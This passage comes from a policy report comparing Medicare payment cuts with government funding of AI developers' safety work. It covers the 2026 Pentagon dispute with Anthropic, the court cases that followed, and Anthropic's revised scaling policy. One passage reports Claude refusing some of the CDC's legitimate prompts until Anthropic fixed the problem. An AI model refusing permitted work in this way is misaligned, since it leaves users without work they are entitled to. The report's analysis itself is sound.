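### Studies that found little or nothing

Many studies find no effect of payment on deaths. When Medicare introduced fixed prices per admission in 1983, hospitals shortened patients' stays and discharged more of them in unstable condition, but the research that Wu and Shen review found no effect on deaths within a year. Private insurers forced prices down in the 1990s, again with no noticeable change in patients' outcomes. Several studies of the 1997 law also found little or no effect on deaths, but they followed patients only until 2001, and Wu and Shen found no effect that early either.

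Another null result is harder to explain by timing. A hospital can ask a Medicare board to count it as part of a neighbouring area where Medicare pays more. Kaestner and Guardado studied these reclassifications and found that a payment difference of about 10 per cent had "no meaningful effect" on nurse staffing or patients' outcomes, Healthcare Economist reports.

*Hospital Payment and Quality* (2026) uses the same board's decisions with much more data, covering 1,550 hospitals and almost 5,000 payment changes between 2006 and 2019. The board follows fixed rules, so whether a hospital wins or loses is close to random. Winning raised Medicare's fees by about 2 per cent, and losing lowered them by slightly more. Hospitals that won spent more on administration and care. Their patients were more satisfied, and death rates and some other measures of quality tended to improve. Hospitals that lost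 hardly changed their spending.

If that pattern held for AI, a government could pay for better safety work for a few years, stop, and keep part of the improvement. But these results come from a conference abstract, which reports the direction of the effects on quality but not their size. The cuts were also very small. A hospital can absorb a 2 per cent loss on its Medicare patients, especially if it hopes to win its next application, so the study can't show what it would do after a loss like those of 1997.

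Providers can also respond by changing how many people they serve. In 2007 Medicare began paying more for severely ill patients and less for others, which moved about $2 billion a year between hospitals. Gross, Sacarny and colleagues (2021) found in *Regulated Revenues and Hospital Behavior* that an extra $1,000 per patient, or about 12 per cent, led a hospital to admit 11 per cent more Medicare patients. The hospital also employed more nurses but kept each patient for a shorter time. The effect on quality was unclear, though if anything higher payments improved it. Similarly, an AI developer paid less for testing might test fewer models, each as carefully as before.

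### Who bears the loss

White and Wu (2014), in *How Do Hospitals Cope with Sustained Slow Growth in Medicare Prices?*, followed hospitals' accounts from 1996 to 2009. Non-profit hospitals cut operating costs by as much as they lost in revenue, so their profits didn't change. For-profit hospitals didn't offset the loss with cost cuts, and their profits fell by the full amount. According to AJMC's *Hospitals Slash Labor Costs to Make Up for Lost Medicare Revenue*, hospitals on average cut 1.7 full-time jobs for every $100,000 of lost Medicare revenue, a third of them nursing jobs. White and Wu didn't study how these cuts affected patients.

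One explanation for why non-profit hospitals cut care first is that for-profit hospitals have already made every saving that pays, so a lower price gives them nothing more to cut. A non-profit that had been spending its surplus on extra staff has to stop. In the worked example, the for-profit hospital would still cut quality, because each additional patient is worth less to it. The accounts suggest that this incentive was weak, probably because patients are slow to notice quality, and insurers and doctors often choose the hospital for them.

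White and Wu also found that hospitals responded to gains and losses in roughly the same way, which contradicts the pattern in *Hospital Payment and Quality*. Their study covers changes that built up over many years, while a decision by the Medicare board is a single small change. Hospitals may need time to reduce their costs, so a cut that doesn't affect quality in the first year may still lower it by the fifth.

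The 2008 financial crisis tested how providers respond to losing a lump sum. Many non-profit hospitals lost money on their investments. This didn't change what they earned from each additional patient, so a profit-seeking hospital with enough cash should have carried on as before. According to California Healthline's *Most Not-for-Profit Hospitals Kept Recession Prices Steady*, hospitals with investment losses were more likely to cut spending on information technology, including systems for ordering drugs and tests electronically, and on unprofitable services such as trauma care and addiction treatment. Few patients would notice that the technology was missing. The losses mattered to these hospitals either because they were short of cash or because they had been using the returns to pay for work they valued.

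### Higher charges for other buyers

A provider might avoid cutting quality by charging its private customers more. Health economists call this cost shifting, and hospitals often give it as a reason to oppose Medicare cuts. A hospital can do this only if it could already have charged private patients more before the cut.

Suppose that a hospital charging private patients a price of p attracts 100 − p of them, and that each costs 40 to treat. This is the same market as in the earlier monopoly pricing example, so the hospital's profit peaks at 900 when it charges 70. If it already charges 70 when Medicare cuts its payments, raising the private price would only reduce its profit further.

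A charitable hospital might choose to charge 60 and earn 800. If a Medicare cut then costs it 50, it can make up the whole loss by charging about 63. A second cut of the same size takes the price to 70, and after that the hospital can't recover anything more. In *Does Shift Happen?*, Baker (2025) makes the general point that a hospital can shift costs only if it has unused market power, and can keep doing so only while some remains.

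Private prices can even fall when Medicare cuts its payment. In a full hospital, a bed that goes to a private patient can't go to a Medicare patient. If a Medicare patient would have brought in 20 more than the cost of treatment, a private patient costs the hospital 60, including that lost 20, and the best private price is 80. If Medicare then pays 10 less, the private patient costs the hospital 50, and the best private price falls to 75.

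*Cost Shifting or Cost Cutting?* (Cutler, 1998) found that hospitals recovered every dollar of Medicare cuts from private insurers in the late 1980s, but very little in the early 1990s. In the later period they cut beds and nurses instead, and a few closed, but they didn't buy less high-technology equipment. Between the two periods, private insurers had begun to bargain harder over prices and control which hospitals their members used. Cost shifting was less common in places where more people had such insurance. Wu and Shen cite earlier research by Wu, which found that hospitals recovered about 21 per cent of the 1997 cuts from private payers.

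White (2013), in *Contrary to Cost-Shifting Theory*, studied 257 hospital markets from 1995 to 2009 and found the reverse of cost shifting, with private prices growing more slowly where Medicare's did. In the third of markets where Medicare's prices grew most slowly, they rose by 2.4 per cent a year and private prices by 3.0 per cent, according to the National Institute for Health Care Reform's *Contrary to Conventional Cost-Shifting Wisdom*. In the third where Medicare's prices grew fastest, the figures were 3.6 and 4.2 per cent. White estimates that a 10 per cent cut in Medicare's prices lowers private prices by 3 or 8 per cent, depending on the statistical method. He suggests hospitals may have reduced their costs for all patients, or lowered prices to attract more private ones.

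### Two findings that seem to conflict

*Who Pays in Pay for Performance?* (Darden, McCarthy and Barrette, 2018) reached a conclusion much closer to cost shifting. From 2012, Medicare paid hospitals up to 3 per cent less if they had too many patients return soon after treatment or scored badly on other measures. The study used the actual payments of three large insurers to 1,386 hospitals between 2010 and 2015. Private payments rose by 1.4 per cent at penalised hospitals relative to the others. The increase was worth about $183,700 a year per hospital, nearly 70 per cent of the average loss of $271,000 from the penalties.

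Private patients seem to have got little for this money. Darden and colleagues found no significant improvement in how often private patients were readmitted, and no clear change in the length of their stays or the cost of their treatment. The hospitals may still have made improvements that these measures miss, such as using checklists or hiring staff to monitor high-risk patients.

There are several ways to reconcile this with White's result:

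- Some private insurers' contracts tie their prices to Medicare's. A general cut by Medicare then lowers private prices automatically. The penalties reduced what a hospital received but left Medicare's basic price alone, so they wouldn't have this effect.
- White could compare only regions. Austin Frakt, in *Dynamic cost-shifting theory is hereby put to rest*, accepts his conclusion but regrets that he had no prices for single hospitals. In a region where most hospitals lower their prices and a few raise them, the average falls.
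- The increase that Darden and colleagues found came mainly from hospitals with the fewest publicly insured patients, whose private payments rose by 3.9 per cent. These hospitals matter most to insurers and so have more bargaining power. Hospitals with an above-average share of public patients showed no increase.
- A penalty for poor quality may lead a hospital to spend more on improvement, which it then asks insurers to help pay for. A lower price gives it no such reason.

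The first and third explanations seem the most convincing, though nobody has tested them against each other. The 1.4 per cent estimate may also be too high. Among hospitals that Medicare first penalised in 2014 or 2015, private payments were already following a different trend before the penalties began. When Darden and colleagues allowed for this, the estimate fell to 1.0 per cent.

Private insurers pay hospitals much more than Medicare does, and the gap is growing. TechTarget reports that private hospital prices rose by 30 per cent between April 2019 and April 2026, while Medicare's rose by 21 per cent. But as Baker points out, a gap doesn't show that the low price caused the high one. High private prices can even cause Medicare's payments to fall short, because a hospital that can charge private insurers a lot has more to spend on staff and buildings, which raises its costs for every patient.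 Baker concludes that hospitals facing a public cut are more likely to reduce costs than to shift them to private insurers.

A frontier developer that is short of chips resembles the full hospital. If it loses a government customer, it has more computing power to sell to other customers, so its private prices are more likely to fall than rise. But like the charitable hospital, it may have been charging less than it could, perhaps to win customers from its rivals, in which case it could raise prices to recover some of the loss.

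### Conditions for a cut in quality

The hospital studies and the model suggest that quality is most at risk when the payer provides a large share of revenue, the payment is marginal, quality is hard to see, other buyers don't demand it, no legal minimum prevents the provider from cutting it, and the provider is short of cash. In late 2026, frontier developers meet only some of these conditions.

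They clearly don't meet the first. Gross and colleagues put Medicare's share of hospital revenue at roughly half, while even $100 million from the US government would be a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue. In the model, a provider that gets 1 per cent of its customers from the government lowers quality by half a per cent when the government cuts the price it pays by a fifth. Outside researchers who depend on public grants are much more exposed. A university team funded only by AISI would probably stop its work if that funding ended.

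Most government payments to developers grow with how much officials use the models, not with how safe the models are. When a developer loses a government customer, as Anthropic lost the Pentagon, it has one less reason to provide whatever that customer wanted, which may or may not have included safety. Ending a fixed payment for testing doesn't remove such a reason. It ends only the work that the money added, so a government whose money had added little could withdraw it with little harm. If a £10 million grant had added only £6 million worth of tests, as in the earlier example, ending it would save the public £10 million and lose only those tests.

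Developers meet the third condition because clients still can't check most of their safety work. In the formula, quality that clients can't see has a low value of a, so the provider has little commercial reason to supply it and a price cut has little left to remove. The danger comes when a developer supplies such quality for other reasons and then needs to save money. Like the hospitals in 2008, it can cut what few customers will miss. The harm may also take years to show up. In the heart attack study, hospitals cut nurses years before anyone could detect the effect on deaths, and deaths are far easier to measure than the risk that a model will help someone make a weapon.

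Other buyers' demand for safety depends on the danger. Businesses would still want accurate models if every government contract ended, but few will pay to protect strangers from a pathogen. Developers meet the condition for that kind of safety.

They also meet the condition about the law. Lindrooth and colleagues argue that a hospital that has long lost money may not respond to a further cut, because it has already reduced quality to the minimum that regulators or its own principles allow. A legal minimum could protect the public in the same way, but no American law yet sets a minimum for how safe a frontier model must be. The Illinois law holds developers only to their own policies, and the White House accord's standards for internal controls aren't ready. The export controls on Fable 5 showed that the government can stop a model it considers unsafe. Fear of being stopped may work as a rough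 minimum, though a developer can't know in advance where that minimum lies.

Anthropic has enough cash but is short of computing power. If a government withdrew chips lent for safety tests, Anthropic might be unable to replace them quickly at a reasonable price, and would have to cut the computing power it gives to customers, research or the tests themselves. A developer with smaller cash reserves would face the same choice about how to spend its money. The hospital evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about a collapse in a developer's private income than about a cut in public money. Private customers provide nearly all the revenue, so losing many of them could leave the developer short of cash. In late 2026, neither the law nor the remaining customers would do much to protect safety work that benefits only outsiders.

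## What happened when AI developers lost government money

Neither the British nor the American government is known to pay a frontier developer specifically for safety work, so there is no known case of either withdrawing such funding. The nearest case is the Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026, but the Pentagon was buying models for general military use and wanted fewer restrictions on them. The break is therefore evidence about whether a small customer can change a developer's safety terms, but not about whether a safety grant increases a developer's safety work or what happens when the grant ends.

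### The contracts of 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The contracts were meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's contract ran for two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year on average.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had separate versions called Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how these differ from the commercial model. Anthropic trains the commercial model to follow human values, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity as it happens, and requires users to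 agree to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the safeguards can only record a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy is purely a contract term, because Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon does with the model and has no technical means of stopping it.

The usage policy for the military was also looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

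Unlike many hospitals, a developer can give the government a different product than it gives other customers. If the government wants fewer safeguards, the developer can keep them for everyone else, which makes it easier to agree.

### Two limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a new internal platform, and told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow the military and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

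Anthropic gave somewhat different reasons for the two limits. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, the company called today's models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which is a judgement about safety quality. Its main objection to mass surveillance was that it violates fundamental rights, which would apply however well the model worked. In the negotiations, Anthropic also said that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

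On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", then gave it three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a supplier out of sensitive military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were inconsistent, since one implied that the company was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

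Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, including those unrelated to defence. No American company had received the label before. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal letter, the Pentagon official leading the negotiations told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close".

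### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the law on supply chain risks allows. The government's appeal against the March order was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

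The ruling did not restore Anthropic's business with the Pentagon. The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label* reports that Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and that government lawyers had already told her the Pentagon would finish phasing out Anthropic's products by 30 September. It is unclear when the contracts ended. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Pentagon cancelled them in March, but the government argued in the California case that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

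On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' defence work. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026) thinks this one will probably succeed, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

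The majority's reasoning could matter more for safety than the lost contract. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the judges pointed to restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude, which had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". The California record contains one episode of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial model refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic fixed the problem.

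On the majority's reading, training a model to refuse harmful requests can count against its developer. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the judges did not require a finding of malice, and warns that the ability to "manipulate" a product might now be enough. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, objecting that Congress had been thinking of sabotage by foreign adversaries, not of an American company openly building in safety restrictions. If the ruling stands, developers that sell to the Pentagon have a reason to train fewer refusals into their government models. It isn't publicly known whether any has done so.

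### The sums at stake

When Anthropic sued in March, its executives gave the courts sworn estimates of what the government's measures might cost. The Standard lists these estimates, and the table compares them with the company's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). The Congressional Research Service reports run-rate revenue of $14 billion on 12 February and more than $30 billion on 6 April.

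| Revenue at risk | Amount | Share of February run rate | Share of April run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 Pentagon contract, at its yearly maximum | $100 million | 0.7 per cent | 0.3 per cent |
| Yearly revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts | over $150 million | 1.1 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| Yearly revenue expected from the whole public sector in 2026 | over $500 million | 3.6 per cent | 1.7 per cent |
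| The whole business, reading "multiple billions" as $2 billion | $2 billion | 14 per cent | 7 per cent |

Most of the loss the executives feared would have come from private customers. The dispute led one financial technology company to halve a $10 million contract and disrupted talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions. A partner that served the Food and Drug Administration switched to a rival's model, which cost Anthropic an expected $100 million or more in later business. Over a hundred business customers asked what might happen to them if they stayed.

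The government's share of a developer's revenue therefore understates its power over the developer. When the government called Anthropic a security risk and forbade contractors to deal with the company, it put at risk many times what it was paying. The hospital model, in which a payer that provides 1 per cent of revenue has almost no influence on quality, doesn't account for this effect, because a hospital's other patients don't leave when Medicare disapproves of the hospital.

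The estimates may be too high, because Anthropic needed to show serious harm to get the measures blocked. The figure of multiple billions also assumed the measures would stay in force all year, but Lin blocked them after less than four weeks. Anthropic's run rate more than doubled between February and April, although it might have grown faster without the dispute. On 19 November, with the Washington designation still in force, the company raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about 400 times the most the Pentagon contract could have paid.

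### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

A customer worth about 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue got the company to offer to drop most of its restrictions on military use. Anthropic gave up little by this, because the concessions applied to one customer's contract and it couldn't enforce the restrictions anyway. It couldn't enforce the two remaining limits either, but it kept them even when the government threatened a far larger part of its business.

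Anthropic may have refused for several reasons, and the case doesn't show which ones mattered. It told the Pentagon that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values" and its founding purpose. It could also afford to lose the contract, and it may have expected to win in court. Refusing had commercial benefits too. The Congressional Research Service notes that on 28 February Claude became the most popular free app on Apple's US chart, while users were deleting ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. A developer with slower growth, less cash or less public sympathy might have agreed to remove the limits.

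Anthropic also kept working with the government. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, its new model with strong hacking capabilities, and later gave government partners access. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that Anthropic put substantial resources into securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. The company has also committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI to speed up science. That is $50 million a year, half the yearly maximum of the contract it lost.

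### The rivals' terms

At the February meeting, Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. It accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and left it in control of the models' safeguards. Its published terms on autonomous weapons rest largely on existing law and Pentagon policy, whereas Anthropic wanted a limit based on its own view of what Claude could do reliably. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", but he was hardly a neutral judge, because Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI.

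By 1 May the Pentagon had reportedly agreed to use models from xAI, Google and six other companies in classified systems. The full terms are not public, so it is hard to tell how much each developer conceded, or whether it would have insisted on any limits.

Public money can weaken safety terms in this way even if no developer changes its mind. When a government moves its business to suppliers that set fewer limits, its officials end up using less restricted models, and the suppliers that object least earn the most. This revenue is small for companies this large, but the designation added a potentially much larger penalty for objecting.

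### Anthropic's safety policy

On 24 February, the day Hegseth set his deadline, Anthropic also published a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for testing and safeguarding models as they become more capable. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell short of what a model's abilities required. The new version removed the commitment to pause regardless of what rivals do, and instead promised regular public reports on risk and a published list of safety goals.

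The court's account of the negotiations offers little evidence that pressure from Washington led Anthropic to loosen the policy, as some people suspected because of the timing. It describes months of emails and meetings about how the military could use Claude, but mentions no demand about when Anthropic should pause training or how it should test its models. Dropping the promise would not have helped meet Hegseth's terms, which the company publicly refused two days later.

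Anthropic attributed the change mostly to competition. It argued that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and that a single company cannot provide some of the safeguards the most capable models will need. It also complained that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and that American policy had turned towards competitiveness. On this account, Washington contributed to the change by not passing laws, rather than by threatening to cancel a contract.

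Competition is the better explanation, because it would have put the same pressure on Anthropic even if the company had never sold anything to the Pentagon. A connection remains possible, since the Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic since the autumn and companies don't always give their real reasons.

### Cuts to public research

Cuts to public research on AI safety would be a better test of whether developers' own work depends on public money, but few cuts so far have directly affected this field. In 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the computer science research at American universities, cancelled more than a thousand grants, mainly for work on diversity and misinformation. That work overlaps with AI safety only in some areas, such as research on biased models. The administration also asked Congress to cut the foundation's budget for fiscal 2026 by more than half,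 but Congress kept most of it. The government removed the word "safety" from CAISI's name in June 2025, but the institute's funding barely changed.

Developers' own safety work did not visibly decline after these cuts. Anthropic and OpenAI both expanded some of theirs in 2026, but they were responding to dangers in their own models, so the increases are almost no evidence of the cuts' effect.

In theory, developers should do more safety work after a cut in government funding if public research had been crowding out their own, and less if they had been relying on it for methods and trained staff. If both effects were large, they could roughly cancel out, and an outsider would see no change.

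The effect could also be real but too small to notice. If Anthropic had cut its safety compute by $10 million in the first half of 2026 for lack of outside research, the fall would have been under 3 per cent on the rough estimate given earlier. The rapid growth of its total compute spending would have hidden even a much bigger change. There is also no comparison group of similar developers unaffected by the cuts, since all of them can read the same papers and hire from the same universities.

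Any loss of trained people would take the longest to appear. A doctoral student whom a university couldn't afford to admit in 2025 would have been ready to join a developer in about 2030. Arora and colleagues found that companies at the technological frontier benefit more than others from new doctoral graduates, so cuts to university research may harm developers' safety work most by reducing the number of these graduates.
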